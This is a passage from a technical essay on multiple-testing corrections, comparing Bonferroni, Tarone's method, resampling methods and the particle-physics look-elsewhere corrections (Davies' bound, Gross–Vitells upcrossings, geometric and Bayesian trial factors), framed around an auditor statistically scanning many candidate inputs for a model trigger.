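They also prove that, for a large number of tests, the error rate is at most α(1 − ρ). Dey and Bhandari later proved that, for any positive correlation, the error rate falls to zero as the number of equally correlated tests grows. This is compatible with the result of Gui and colleagues, who fix the number of tests and lower the significance level. Here the level stays at 5% and the number of tests grows, which increases the number of candidates that a bad baseline can push over the threshold together.

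A real scan lies between these limits, so the auditor has to evaluate the formula. For 50,000 tests with a correlation of 0.5, it gives:

| Intended error rate | Actual error rate | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.86% | 5.8 times |
| 1% | 0.25% | 4.0 times |
| 1 in a million | 0.76 in a million | 1.3 times |

The actual error rate falls toward zero slowly as the number of tests grows. Going from 10,000 tests to 50,000 lowers it only from about 1.2% to 0.86%. The Bonferroni correction also converges slowly in the far tail, becoming accurate only at global p-values much smaller than an auditor needs.

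The effect of a factor of 5.8 is easier to judge in standard deviations. Bonferroni's threshold for a 5% error rate is a local p-value of 10⁻⁶, or 4.75σ. With a correlation of 0.5, the threshold that would actually give 5% is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or 4.2σ. If a trigger's statistic averages 5σ, the auditor will find it about 79% of the time with the correct threshold and 60% with Bonferroni's, which is a real loss of power but a smaller one than the factor might suggest.

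Because of the crowding, a long list of flagged candidates is a reason to rerun the baseline before investigating any of them. At the 5% setting, fewer than 1% of clean models produce a false alarm, but those that do produce almost six on average. If the baseline arm is four standard deviations too low, the auditor should expect about 160 false alarms.

A larger baseline arm removes most of the problem. If it has nine times as many runs as each candidate, the correlation drops to 0.1, where Das and Bhandari's simulated error rate was 4.4%. With 20 runs per candidate and 1,000 in the baseline arm, the correlation is below 0.02. The extra 980 runs are negligible next to the million that 50,000 candidates need. When anomalies are rare, these error rates are only a rough guide, because small counts don't follow a bell curve.

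### Counts that jump over the threshold

With small counts, Bonferroni's threshold can be much stricter than the auditor intended, even if the candidates are independent. In the earlier example of 20 runs per candidate and a known baseline of 1%, a 5% family-wise error rate across 50,000 candidates requires a local p-value of at most 10⁻⁶. Five anomalies just miss this threshold, so the auditor needs six, which have a p-value of 3.4 × 10⁻⁸. The expected number of false alarms is then 50,000 × 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.0017, so the actual family-wise error rate is about 0.2% instead of 5%.

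The auditor would do better with fewer runs. With 18 per candidate, five anomalies are enough to pass the threshold, since their p-value is 7.7 × 10⁻⁷. The error rate is then 3.8%, still under 5%. A trigger that works 30% of the time has a 67% chance of producing at least five anomalies in 18 runs, but only a 58% chance of producing at least six in 20. The smaller design also uses 100,000 fewer runs, so it makes sense to compute the attainable p-values before choosing the number of runs.

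In this example, discreteness makes the threshold stricter than necessary but does not inflate the reported global p-value. If the best candidate has six anomalies, Bonferroni gives 0.0017, which is almost exactly the probability that any of the 50,000 candidates would have six or more. Discreteness makes the corrected p-value too large only when the tests differ, so that some candidates could not have reached the smallest observed p-value.

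Fisher's exact test often produces such differences. Suppose each candidate has 12 runs and its own baseline arm of 12 more. At a 1% baseline, about 48,800 of the 50,000 harmless candidates will have no more than one anomaly in their 24 runs. Their p-values can't be lower than 0.5, so the Bonferroni correction counts them all even though they can't cause a false alarm at any sensible threshold.

In 1990, the statistician Robert Tarone proposed leaving such tests out of the count. For *K* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the auditor counts the candidates whose smallest attainable p-value is at most α/*K* and stops at the first *K* that is at least as large as the count. The auditor then tests only those candidates at a threshold of α/*K*. There are at most *K* of them, so the union bound again limits the error rate to α.

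The gain can be large, as the partial trigger from the previous section shows. It had six anomalies in 12 runs and none in its baseline arm, which gives a p-value of 0.007. Multiplied by 50,000, that is far too large to be significant. But only about four harmless candidates should have as many as four anomalies in total, and usually none will have five. With four anomalies, the smallest attainable p-value is 0.047, so for *K* = 1 the count is five, made up of those four candidates and the trigger. For *K* = 2, the threshold is 0.025, and a candidate needs at least five anomalies to reach it. Only the trigger has that many, so the procedure stops there and flags it. The actual error rate in this example is still below 1%.

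Tarone's method works because the auditor selects candidates by their total number of anomalies, which under the null hypothesis gives no information about which arm they occurred in. This requires a separate baseline arm for each candidate, or 600,000 extra runs here. If the candidates shared one baseline arm, many would have no anomalies of their own, so the auditor could work out the baseline's anomalies from the totals and this justification would fail. The method also helps little when anomalies are common. At a baseline of 45%, a typical candidate has about 11 anomalies in 24 runs, so too many candidates remain in the count. If harmless tokens really change the anomaly rate, they can pass Tarone's test as easily as Bonferroni's.

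### Measured error rates

Arawjo ran simulations for the statistics package evalstats to measure how much these sources of slack matter in ordinary AI evaluations. The simulations compared every pair among 3, 5, 10 or 20 conditions, such as models or prompts, tested on the same items, with an intended family-wise error rate of 5%. Arawjo defined power as the share of simulations in which the best condition differed significantly from every other condition.

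| Method | Error rate: pass/fail | Error rate: 0–1 scores | Error rate: 1–5 ratings | Power: pass/fail | Power: 0–1 scores | Power: 1–5 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 3.1% | 2.9% | 21.0% | 39.3% | 38.2% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 3.1% | 2.9% | 21.9% | 40.5% | 39.4% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 3.1% | 2.9% | 22.8% | 41.6% | 40.5% |
| Max-T | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.3% | 21.9% | 40.4% | 39.5% |
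| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.3% | 22.8% | 41.5% | 40.5% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 22.9% | 41.6% | 40.6% |

Holm's method starts with Bonferroni's threshold, so the two have the same error rate when every null hypothesis is true. After each significant result, Holm's method divides the significance level by the number of tests that remain. This does almost nothing for a scan with one trigger, because the divisor only drops from 50,000 to 49,999. Shaffer's method also uses logical relations between pairwise comparisons, which a list of phrases doesn't have. The other three methods resample the data to estimate how large the biggest statistic gets by chance, which accounts for the correlations.

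Max-T is the closest comparison for a scan, because it applies a single threshold to all the tests. Its power was only about one percentage point higher than Bonferroni's, even though Bonferroni's error rate was well below 5%. Resampling also sometimes pushed the error rate above 5%, to 6.9% for Westfall–Young on pass/fail data with 50 items and 7.8% for Romano–Wolf on real benchmark results with only ten items.

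The pass/fail results show the effect of discreteness. With 15 items, Bonferroni's error rate was 0.2%. It rose to 1.0% with 30 items, 2.6% with 100 and 3.8% with 1,000, close to its rate for the other kinds of score. Most of the remaining gap is probably due to correlation, since comparisons of model A with B and of A with C share the results for A. The modest losses here don't contradict the sixfold overstatement for 50,000 candidates that all share a small baseline arm, because even 20 conditions make only 190 comparisons, and most pairs of comparisons have no condition in common.

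Bonferroni has also worked well for a related auditing task. Companies sometimes update a model behind an online service without telling the developers who use it. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) tried to detect such changes from the generated text in *You've Changed*. They measured 11 features, including word count, sentiment and vocabulary variety, and tested whether each feature's distribution differed between two samples. They concluded that the model had changed if any p-value fell below the Bonferroni threshold.

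To measure sensitivity, Dima and colleagues mixed text from two OpenAI models and varied the proportions. With 11,000 texts per sample, the Bonferroni test detected every 4-percentage-point difference in the mixture but no 3-point differences. With 22,000 texts, it detected every 3-point difference but no 2-point differences. Testing word count alone did slightly better, finding 97% of the 3-point differences in the smaller samples and 84% of the 2-point differences in the larger ones. A developer who didn't know in advance that word count was the best feature would therefore lose about one percentage point of sensitivity by testing all 11 features. Fisher's method, another way to combine p-values, did exactly as well as Bonferroni in these comparisons, but it requires independent tests, so Dima and colleagues had to pick three features that were "arguably independent".

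## How particle physics corrects a smooth scan

The Bonferroni correction does not depend on the order of the candidates. In a mass scan, the order is informative because neighbouring masses give nearly the same result. A physicist can therefore treat *q*(*m*) as one continuous curve and calculate how often its highest peak reaches a given height by chance. The statistician Robert Davies solved this problem in papers published in 1977 and 1987, and Gross and Vitells turned his solution into a procedure that needs only about 100 simulations.

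### Why the usual theory fails

For a single mass *m* fixed in advance, the statistic *q*(*m*) is twice the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the data under the best fit with a bump at *m* and their probability under the best fit without one. By Wilks' theorem, when the simpler model is true and the data are plentiful, such a statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter in the larger model. Because the mass is fixed, the only extra parameter is the height of the bump, so *q*(*m*) behaves like the square of one standard normal variable. A 4σ result therefore has *q* = 16.

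If the mass is free as well, the fit has two extra parameters, but a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom does not apply. Wilks' theorem, which would justify using it, assumes that every parameter has a true value for the fit to approach as the data accumulate. When the height is zero, the mass has no true value, because a bump of height zero at 120 GeV is the same model as a bump of height zero at 500 GeV. The fit therefore places the bump wherever the noise is largest. In the example that Gross and Vitells use, the probability of exceeding a level of *c* = 16 is close to 0.0019, almost six times the 0.00034 given by the chi-square formula, exp(−*c*/2).

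Statisticians call the mass a nuisance parameter that is present only under the alternative hypothesis. The same problem arises outside physics, for instance when a regression line may change slope at an unknown point. Grosso and colleagues cite such an example from Davies' 1987 paper, in which a test that ignored the scan had a false-positive rate of 20.8% instead of 5%.

### Davies' bound

Suppose that the highest point of the observed curve is at level *c*. How could a curve from background alone get above that level? Either it is already above *c* at the lower end of the mass range, or it starts below and rises through *c* somewhere along the way. A point where it rises through the level is an upcrossing. Writing ν(*c*) for the expected number of upcrossings of *c*,

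P(max q > c) ≤ P(q > c at the lower end) + P(at least one upcrossing of c) ≤ p_local + ν(c).

This is Davies' bound. The first term is the local p-value because *q* has the same distribution at every mass. The last step uses the same inequality as the Bonferroni correction but counts different events. If a fluctuation lifts 20 neighbouring test points above the level, the Bonferroni correction counts 20 events, while Davies' bound counts one.

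The bound is still somewhat loose, because a curve can rise through the level more than once. A second upcrossing becomes very unlikely at high levels. Algeri and van Dyk (2017), in *Testing One Hypothesis Multiple Times*, state that the looseness vanishes as the level rises, provided the correlation between two positions fades as the distance between them grows.

To calculate ν(*c*), let *Z*(*m*) be the square root of *q*(*m*), with a plus sign for an excess of events and a minus sign for a deficit. At each mass, *Z* is a standard normal variable. The curve rises through the level *u* = √*c* within a short interval only if it is just below *u* and heading upward. The number of upcrossings per unit of mass is therefore the probability density of *Z* at *u*, multiplied by the average upward slope, with downward slopes counted as zero. The density is exp(−*u*²/2)/√(2π). The slope is also normally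 distributed and doesn't depend on the height of the curve. If its standard deviation at mass *m* is *s*(*m*), the average upward slope is *s*(*m*)/√(2π). Multiplying the two and adding up over the range gives

ν(c) = exp(−c/2) × (1/2π) ∫ s(m) dm.

This counts only excesses, and including deficits would double the number. The integral contains everything specific to the experiment, and the level appears only in the exponential.

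### The Gross and Vitells procedure

The slope can be hard to calculate for a realistic search. Gross and Vitells avoid the calculation by counting upcrossings at a low level, where they are common, and using the exponential to predict the number at the high level. For a bump with one fitted signal parameter, its height, the steps are:

1. Simulate about 100 data sets that contain only background.
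2. Fit each one at closely spaced masses, exactly as in the real search, to get its curve *q*(*m*).
3. Choose a low level *c*₀, count how often each curve rises through it, and take the average, ν(*c*₀).
4. Extrapolate to the highest value *c* in the real data with ν(*c*) = ν(*c*₀) × exp(−(*c* − *c*₀)/2).
5. Add the local p-value at *c*.

Their example is a Gaussian bump on a background that rises and then falls, with masses from 0 to 120 and a bump that gets wider as the mass increases. In 100 simulations, the curve rose through *c*₀ = 0.5 an average of 4.34 times, with an uncertainty of 0.11. Suppose the highest peak in the real data has *q* = 16. Then

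ν(16) = 4.34 × exp(−(16 − 0.5)/2) = 0.00187.

The example counts deficits as well as excesses, so the local p-value is 0.00006, twice the usual figure for 4σ. The global p-value is at most 0.00193, and the trial factor is about 31. The test statistic would rise past 16 in only about one background simulation in 500, so a direct count in 100 simulations would probably have found none. Gross and Vitells estimate that a direct count for a 5σ result would need around ten million simulations.

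Most searches look only for excesses. Grosso and colleagues point out that this halves both the local p-value and the number of upcrossings, so the trial factor stays the same. With the numbers from the example:

| Local significance | Local p-value | Global p-value | Trial factor | Global significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 0.00135 | 0.032 | 24 | 1.85σ |
| 4σ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 31 | 3.1σ |
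| 5σ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 37 | 4.25σ |
| 6σ | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 44 | 5.35σ |

*Excesses only, calculated from 4.34 upcrossings at c₀ = 0.5.*

Gross and Vitells also rewrite the bound in a form that explains the failure of the naive calculation. With both signs counted, it becomes

p_global ≈ p_local + 5.58 × exp(−c/2).

The factor exp(−*c*/2) is the p-value from the chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. The scan therefore behaves as if it had 5.58 independent regions, in each of which the mass acts like an ordinary second parameter. The naive calculation allows for only one such region, so its p-value is too small by a factor of almost six.

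Gross and Vitells compared the bound with about a million simulations and found excellent agreement at high levels. Ananiev and Read (2022), in *Gaussian Process-based calculation of look-elsewhere trials factor*, repeated the example with a million simulations and counted 4.307 upcrossings on average, which agrees with the original 4.34.

The bound is inaccurate at low significance levels. At 2σ it gives a global p-value of 0.4 for excesses alone and 0.8 with deficits included, and at lower levels it exceeds 1. Ananiev and Read propose simulating the curve directly instead. They estimate the correlations between the curve's values at all the masses from one specially constructed data set per bin, then draw random normal curves with those correlations. In a search modelled on Higgs decays to two photons, a laptop drew ten million curves in 27 seconds, whereas fitting simulated data produced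 about two curves per second.

A low level *c*₀ gives more upcrossings and a smaller statistical error, but the curve may dip below the level and return between neighbouring grid points, so the count misses a crossing. In a test by Ananiev and Read, the count began to fall short once the grid spacing exceeded about a third of the distance over which the curve stays correlated. For a search with *k* fitted signal parameters, such as separate bump heights in *k* decay channels, the extrapolation has an extra factor of (*c*/*c*₀)^((*k*−1)/2). Gross and Vitells recommend *c*₀ = *k* − 1 if *k* is at least 2.

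### What makes the trial factor large

The integral in Davies' formula grows in proportion to the length of the scan, provided the added masses resemble those already scanned. It also depends on how quickly *q*(*m*) varies, and this depends on the template width, which is the width of the bump that the physicist fits. With a wide template, the fit smooths out narrow background fluctuations, and fits at neighbouring masses use mostly the same events, so *q*(*m*) changes slowly and has fewer peaks. Two teams that scan the same data with different assumed widths will therefore have different trial factors. The histogram's bin width has little effect as long as the bins are much narrower than the template.

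For a narrow Gaussian template of standard deviation *w* and a scan of length *L*, Grosso and colleagues derive

trial factor ≈ 1 + κ × L/w,

where κ is 0.93 at a local significance of 3σ, 1.2 at 4σ and 1.5 at 5σ. Halving the template width nearly doubles the trial factor. Dorigo's rule of dividing the range by the width is about right at 3σ, but at 5σ it gives a trial factor about a third too small.

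Grosso and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated search with *L* = 10 and *w* = 0.2. At *q* = 10, just above 3σ, the formula gives a trial factor of 49, compared with 52 from the Gross and Vitells procedure and 50 from a direct count in 300,000 simulations. For wide templates, the formula's trial factor can be much too low, because the background fit absorbs part of the bump and changes the correlations. The upcrossing count includes this effect because the simulations go through the same fit.

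When the width varies, the formula uses the number of widths that fit into the range. In Ananiev and Read's version of the Gross and Vitells example, the template widens from 2.75 GeV at a mass of 5 GeV to 8.5 GeV at 120 GeV, so the range holds about 23 widths. The formula gives a trial factor of 28 at 4σ, compared with about 30 from their count of upcrossings.

The growth with local significance is less intuitive. As the level rises, the expected number of upcrossings falls in proportion to the height of the bell curve at that level. The local p-value is the area under the bell curve beyond the level, and far out this area is roughly the height divided by the number of standard deviations. The ratio of the two is therefore roughly proportional to the local significance. For Gross and Vitells' example, the approximation is

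trial factor ≈ 1 + √(π/2) × 5.58 × (local significance in σ),

which adds about seven for every σ.

A trial factor should therefore always come with the significance at which it applies. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing*, use a trial factor of about 26, defined at 3σ, for the ATLAS Higgs search. ATLAS's p-values for the full mass range imply a trial factor of about 100 at 5.9σ. The higher significance explains only part of the difference, because the formula above would reduce 100 only to about 55 at 3σ.

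### Searches in several dimensions

A signal may have more than one unknown property, such as a mass and a width, or two coordinates on the sky. The statistic is then a surface instead of a curve, so there are no upcrossings to count. *Estimating the significance of a signal in a multi-dimensional search* (Vitells and Gross, 2011) uses the Euler characteristic instead. In two dimensions, this is the number of separate regions where the surface is above a given level, minus the number of holes in them. At a high level there are no holes and rarely more than one region, so the expected Euler characteristic is close to the probability that the surface reaches that level anywhere.

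For two dimensions and one fitted signal parameter, the formula is

p_global ≈ p_local + exp(−c/2) × (N₁ + √c × N₂).

The formula has two unknown constants, so physicists have to measure the average Euler characteristic at two low levels to find them. Vitells and Gross did this for a search for point sources over part of the sky with IceCube, a neutrino telescope at the South Pole. From 20 background simulations they obtained *N*₁ = 33 and *N*₂ = 123, and the resulting p-values agreed in the tail with those from about 200,000 full simulations. With these constants, a point at 4σ has a global p-value of about 0.18 and a trial factor of about 2,800. One of their background-only simulated skies had a point above 4σ.

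If the physicist scans the width of a bump as well as its mass, the narrowest widths contribute most of the trial factor. Grosso and colleagues therefore recommend basing the lower limit on width on a physical reason, such as the detector's resolution. They also describe searches that scan the mass continuously but test only a few separate values of another property, such as a particle's lifetime. This mixed case remains an open problem that neither the smooth-scan formulas nor the standard corrections for a list of tests fully cover.

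### Replacing the simulations with geometry

The constant that Gross and Vitells estimate by simulation can also be calculated from geometry. In *A New Technique for Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Pilla, Loader and Taylor scan with a score statistic, which measures how fast the fit improves when a tiny signal is added at each position. With plenty of data, the normalized score is a standard normal variable at each position, like *Z*(*m*). They approximate the random curve of scores across positions as a sum of fixed shapes with independent normal coefficients.

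Each mass then corresponds to a point on a sphere in many dimensions, and the scan traces a path on its surface. The random coefficients define a direction that is equally likely to point anywhere on the sphere. For coefficients of a given overall size, the curve exceeds the level at some mass if and only if this direction lies within a certain distance of the path. The points within that distance form a tube, so the probability of exceeding the level is the volume of the tube divided by the surface area of the sphere. Averaging this probability over the size of the coefficients gives the global p-value.

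A longer path has a larger tube and therefore a larger trial factor. For a one-dimensional scan, the formula reduces to Davies' bound, where the path's length is the integral of *s*(*m*). Pilla and colleagues calculate that length from the correlations between positions. Their threshold for a 5% error rate produced false alarms in about 5% of 10,000 simulated data sets without a signal.

Bayer and Seljak (2020), in *The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective*, start from Bayesian statistics, in which a hypothesis that spreads its bets over many masses pays a penalty. Before seeing the data, the physicist considers every mass in a range of length *L* equally plausible. Afterwards, the data confine a signal to a narrow peak with standard deviation σₘ. Bayer and Seljak take the ratio of the two volumes as the trial factor:

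N = L / (√(2π) × σₘ), and p_global ≈ 1 − exp(−N × p_local).

Another explanation for why the trials factor grows with significance is that a taller peak can be located more precisely, so σₘ is smaller and the range contains more distinguishable positions.

The method needs no simulations, because σₘ comes from the curvature of the observed peak. In Grosso and colleagues' example, its average trial factor agreed with that of Gross and Vitells to within about 1%. The trial factor varied by about 20% from one data set to another, which would shift a result at the discovery level by less than 0.1σ. But the method assumes that the observed peak is typical of the whole range, so it is less suitable when the resolution changes a lot across that range.

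The lower peaks in the same data can also replace the simulations. Bayer, Seljak and Robnik (2021), in *Self-Calibrating the Look-Elsewhere Effect*, take the *n*th highest peak as the low level and estimate the number of upcrossings there as *n*. If the highest peak has *q* = 25 and the fifth highest has *q* = 9, the global p-value is about 5 × exp(−(25 − 9)/2) = 0.0017. If some of the lower peaks are real signals, the p-value comes out too large, which can hide a discovery.

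### What the method assumes

All these methods rely on more structure than a list of valid p-values. Before using one, an auditor would have to establish the following:

- The candidates lie along a line or in a space where distance has a meaning. "Rising through a level" makes sense only if each candidate has neighbours, and it isn't obvious what the neighbours of a phrase would be.
- The statistic varies smoothly between neighbours. A curve that is too jagged can have infinitely many upcrossings. Algeri and van Dyk suggest a check: repeat the count on finer and finer grids and see whether it settles. If it keeps growing, either the grid is still too coarse or the curve isn't smooth enough.
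- The statistic has the same known distribution at every position, including far out in the tail. The extrapolation depends entirely on this. If the scores followed Student's *t*-distribution with 20 degrees of freedom, using the exponential to go from *c*₀ = 0.5 to *c* = 16 would make the expected number of upcrossings 11 times too small. Algeri and van Dyk give the correct extrapolation for such curves, but the auditor has to know which one applies. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) applies the Gross and Vitells formula to an anomaly search and compares the result with background simulations, because the normal approximation is weakest in the extreme tail.
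- Someone can simulate the null hypothesis, or at least calculate the correlations it implies. Physicists can generate background events from a fitted curve in seconds. If the simulated background is wrong, the upcrossing count can be wrong too. The self-calibrating method avoids simulation only by assuming that the lower peaks are noise.
- The range, the template and the rule for computing the statistic are fixed before anyone looks at the data. The formula corrects for choosing the best mass within the planned scan. It doesn't correct for extending the range towards an interesting excess, or for trying several template widths and reporting the best one.

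## When Bonferroni matches or beats the smooth-scan correction

Even when a search meets all these assumptions, the Bonferroni correction can give a smaller global p-value than counting upcrossings. With 30 tests, Bonferroni always multiplies the local p-value by 30. The upcrossing trial factor grows with the local significance and reaches 37 at 5σ in Gross and Vitells' example, so a physicist who had tested 30 masses in that search and found a 5σ excess would get a smaller global p-value with Bonferroni.

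The two corrections can disagree in this direction because they bound different probabilities. Bonferroni bounds the chance that background alone lifts the curve to the observed level at one or more of the 30 tested masses. The upcrossing method bounds the chance that it does so anywhere in the scanned range, including between those masses.

In *On methods for correcting for the look-elsewhere effect*, Algeri, van Dyk and two colleagues compare the corrections with an inequality. Whenever the statistic rises through the level *c*, at least one test must lie above *c*. The expected number of tests above *c* is *R* × p_local, where *R* is the number of tests. Therefore

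p_local + ν(c) ≤ p_local + R × p_local = (R + 1) × p_local.

By this reasoning, the upcrossing estimate can exceed Bonferroni's by at most one local p-value, which is 10% of the Bonferroni bound for ten tests and about 1% for 80. They conclude that Bonferroni can give the sharper bound when there are few tests, but that any advantage is negligible when there are many.

The upcrossing estimate can exceed the limit set by the inequality. The inequality holds if ν(*c*) counts only rises from one tested mass to the next, but Gross and Vitells' extrapolation estimates ν(*c*) for the continuous curve, which can rise above *c* and fall back between two tests. For 30 tests, the inequality would limit the trial factor to 31, but the trial factor in the example above is 37 at 5σ.

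### A dark matter search with 80 tests

Algeri and colleagues tried both corrections on a realistic search for dark matter. If dark matter particles annihilate into pairs of photons, the photons all have nearly the same energy and form a narrow line in the energy spectrum. They simulated five years of observations of the Virgo galaxy cluster by the Fermi Large Area Telescope, which detects gamma rays from orbit. The simulation produced an average of 64 photons from 35 GeV dark matter particles and 2,391 from the background. They tested for a line at 80 equally spaced energies from 10 to 350 GeV.

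The best of the 80 tests had a local significance of 5.92σ. The Bonferroni correction reduced it to 5.15σ and the upcrossing correction to 5.19σ. The upcrossing result corresponds to a trial factor of about 65, compared with 80 for Bonferroni, so the choice between them made little difference. The geometric method of Pilla and colleagues gave 5.53σ, but in separate simulations with 10 to 500 events it produced more false alarms than its 3σ threshold allowed. The excess shrank as the samples grew.

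One dataset gives little information about error rates, so the team also simulated 100,000 datasets with 2,000 background events each. They analysed each dataset as it was, then again with 30 events added from a line at 9 GeV. They aimed for a global significance of 3σ, which allows a false alarm rate of 0.00135 in the background-only datasets.

| Method | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
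| Smallest local p-value, uncorrected | 0.03033 | 0.895 |
| Bonferroni | 0.00040 | 0.452 |
| Upcrossings | 0.00089 | 0.532 |
| Bonferroni first, then upcrossings if needed | 0.00087 | 0.532 |

Without a correction, false alarms were 22 times as common as the target allowed. Both corrections were stricter than necessary. Bonferroni gave 40 false alarms and the upcrossing method gave 89, while the target allowed 135. Because it was stricter, Bonferroni detected the signal in about eight fewer of every hundred datasets that contained one. That loss matters, but the signal was so weak that even the best available correction found it only about half the time.

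### Trying Bonferroni first

The last row of the table is a rule that Algeri and colleagues propose to save computing time. Calculating the local p-values took about one second per dataset, and the upcrossing correction took more than two minutes. For a permitted error rate α, the rule has three steps:

1. Find the smallest local p-value. If it is above α, stop without claiming a detection, because a correction can only raise it.
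2. Multiply it by the number of tests. If the result is below α, claim a detection.
3. Otherwise, calculate the upcrossing correction and claim a detection only if that p-value is below α.

Of the 100,000 background-only datasets, 97,056 stopped at the first step and 37 at the second, which left 2,907 for the upcrossing calculation. The rule saved about 155 days of computing. With a signal present, 44,294 datasets needed the upcrossing calculation, and the rule saved about 89 days. An auditor could follow the same order and run a compute-intensive calibration only when α falls between the smallest local p-value and its Bonferroni-corrected value.

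Choosing a method after seeing the data can make its stated error rate wrong, a problem that the physicists Feldman and Cousins called "flip-flopping". Suppose two methods each give false alarms in 0.135% of datasets, but never in the same ones. A physicist who accepts a detection from either method will then get false alarms in 0.27% of datasets.

Algeri and colleagues argue that their rule avoids this because the false alarms overlap. The rule's error rate is

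P(Bonferroni rejects) + P(upcrossings reject) − P(both reject).

If the upcrossing p-value is never larger than Bonferroni's, the upcrossing method rejects whenever Bonferroni does. The first and last terms then cancel, leaving only the upcrossing method's error rate.

But the upcrossing p-value is sometimes larger. This happened in 0.375% of the simulated datasets, and it will happen routinely when there are few tests and the significance is high. The rule keeps its protection even then, so their assumption is unnecessary. Both corrected p-values depend on the data only through the highest value of the test statistic, and both fall as that value rises. Each method therefore sets a threshold for the highest value, and accepting a detection from either one means using the lower threshold. If that threshold is Bonferroni's, the rule has Bonferroni's error rate, which the union bound keeps at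 or below α.

This argument requires the physicist to fix the set of tests and the upcrossing count in advance. If each dataset gets its own simulated count, the upcrossing threshold varies slightly between datasets and the overlap may be imperfect. Even with no overlap, the measured error rates would add up to 0.00129, below the permitted 0.00135. In the table, the combined rule has two fewer false alarms than the upcrossing method alone, which is impossible if both used the same p-values, but a difference of two datasets in 100,000 doesn't affect the conclusion.

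This protection does not cover every combination of methods. Pilla and colleagues' method uses a different test statistic, so it can raise a false alarm when the upcrossing method does not. A physicist who calculated both and reported the more significant result would be flip-flopping. Trying several grids and keeping the one that gives the best Bonferroni result has the same effect.

The p-value at which the rule stops is not always a valid global p-value. If the smallest local p-value is 0.002 and α is 0.00135, the rule stops at the first step, before any correction. The decision not to claim a detection is correct, but 0.002 greatly overstates the evidence. Algeri and colleagues plot the rule's p-values and show that those above α are too small. They call these cases uninteresting, which is fair for a physicist who only wants a yes or no at 3σ, but a p-value meant for publication needs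 the full correction.

### The same search on coarse and fine grids

Grosso and colleagues investigated how the comparison depends on the number of tests. They varied only the number of equally spaced masses in their simulated search, whose range is 50 template widths long, and measured the trial factor at *q* = 10.

A scan of this kind has two trial factors. The discrete trial factor applies only to the masses tested and can never exceed their number. The Gross and Vitells procedure estimates the continuous trial factor, which is the limit that the discrete one approaches as the grid becomes finer.

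| | 100 masses | 350 masses |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing, in template widths | 1/2 | 1/7 |
| Bonferroni | 100 | 350 |
| Direct count in 300,000 simulations | 47.8 | 50.2 |
| Upcrossings counted at *q* = 10 | 48.4 | 50.8 |
| Upcrossings extrapolated from *q* = 0.5 | 51.6 | 52.1 |

*Trial factors at q = 10. The direct count has a statistical uncertainty of about 0.45.*

With 350 masses, the Bonferroni factor is seven times the true trial factor. Removing 250 of them lowers the true factor by only about 5%, because most of the removed tests nearly duplicated a neighbour. With the remaining 100 masses, the Bonferroni factor is about twice the true one.

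The extrapolated estimate changes by only 1% between the two grids because the stretches where the curve lies above *q* = 0.5 are wide, and the coarser grid has a point in nearly all of them. A narrow tip above *q* = 10, however, can fit between two tests. For a physicist who tests exactly 100 masses, the extrapolated estimate is about 8% too high, which is harmless. Its statistical uncertainty is about one-twentieth that of the direct count from the same simulations.

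On much coarser grids, Bonferroni becomes the more accurate correction. When the tests are farther apart than the width of the curve's peaks, they are nearly independent, so Bonferroni is accurate. The estimate extrapolated from *q* = 0.5 is then about twice as large as it should be. Grosso and colleagues explain this error in an appendix on grid spacing, and a short calculation reproduces it.

Under the null hypothesis, an independent test exceeds *q* = 0.5 with probability 0.24. The chance of an upcrossing, where one test is below this level and the next is above it, is 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.18. The extrapolation to *q* = 10 multiplies this by exp(−(10 − 0.5)/2) = 0.0087, which gives 0.0016 upcrossings per test. But the true chance that a test exceeds *q* = 10 is the local p-value, 0.00078. For *N* independent tests, the procedure gives a trial factor of about 1 + 2*N* instead of *N*, which is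 41 instead of 20 for 20 tests.

The extrapolation fails here because the exponential describes a smooth curve, where the physicist can move to the top of each peak. This freedom makes high values more common than they are among separate tests. The error grows with the distance of the extrapolation, and at 5σ the same calculation gives an estimate three times too large. Starting from *q* = 7.5 instead of 0.5 nearly removes the error at *q* = 10, but a higher starting level needs a finer grid when the purpose is to estimate the continuous trial factor. In this search, the estimate came within 5% of its final value at a grid spacing of about one template width when the count started at *q* = 0.5, and at about 0.6 widths when it started at 7.5.

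### How far apart the tests are

The number of tests alone does not determine which correction is better. What matters is the spacing between tests compared with the distance over which the statistic stays correlated under the null hypothesis. For narrow Gaussian templates of width *w* at a distance *d* from each other, Grosso and colleagues derive a correlation of

ρ = exp(−d²/(4w²)).

The same formula shows how much sensitivity a coarse grid loses. A bump that lies between two tests raises the statistic at each of them by only ρ times the amount it would at its own position. Here *d* is now the distance from the bump to the test.

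| Spacing, in template widths | Correlation between neighbouring tests | Average result for a 5σ bump halfway between two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.94 | 4.9σ |
| 1 | 0.78 | 4.7σ |
| 2 | 0.37 | 3.9σ |
| 3 | 0.11 | 2.8σ |

Spacing the tests three widths apart makes Bonferroni almost exact, but the search can then miss a strong signal. Spacing them one width apart loses at most 0.3σ of a 5σ bump, and Bonferroni is still fairly accurate. Grosso and colleagues' search needs 51 tests at that spacing. Adjacent tests have a correlation of 0.78, so when one exceeds *q* = 10 by chance, the next also does about 23% of the time. This makes the true trial factor about 40, and Bonferroni's 51 is too large by a little over a quarter. At 5σ, the next test also exceeds the threshold only about 7% of the time, and the true trial factor rises to about 48. The upcrossing estimate for the continuous scan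 is 78 at 5σ, so Bonferroni is clearly better there.

For a range *L* and a spacing *s*, Bonferroni's factor is about *L*/*s*. The continuous trial factor is about κ × *L*/*w*, where *w* is the template width and κ is the same as in the narrow-template formula. The two factors are equal when *s* = *w*/κ, so Bonferroni gives the smaller p-value if the spacing is more than about 1.1 template widths at 3σ, 0.8 at 4σ or 0.7 at 5σ.

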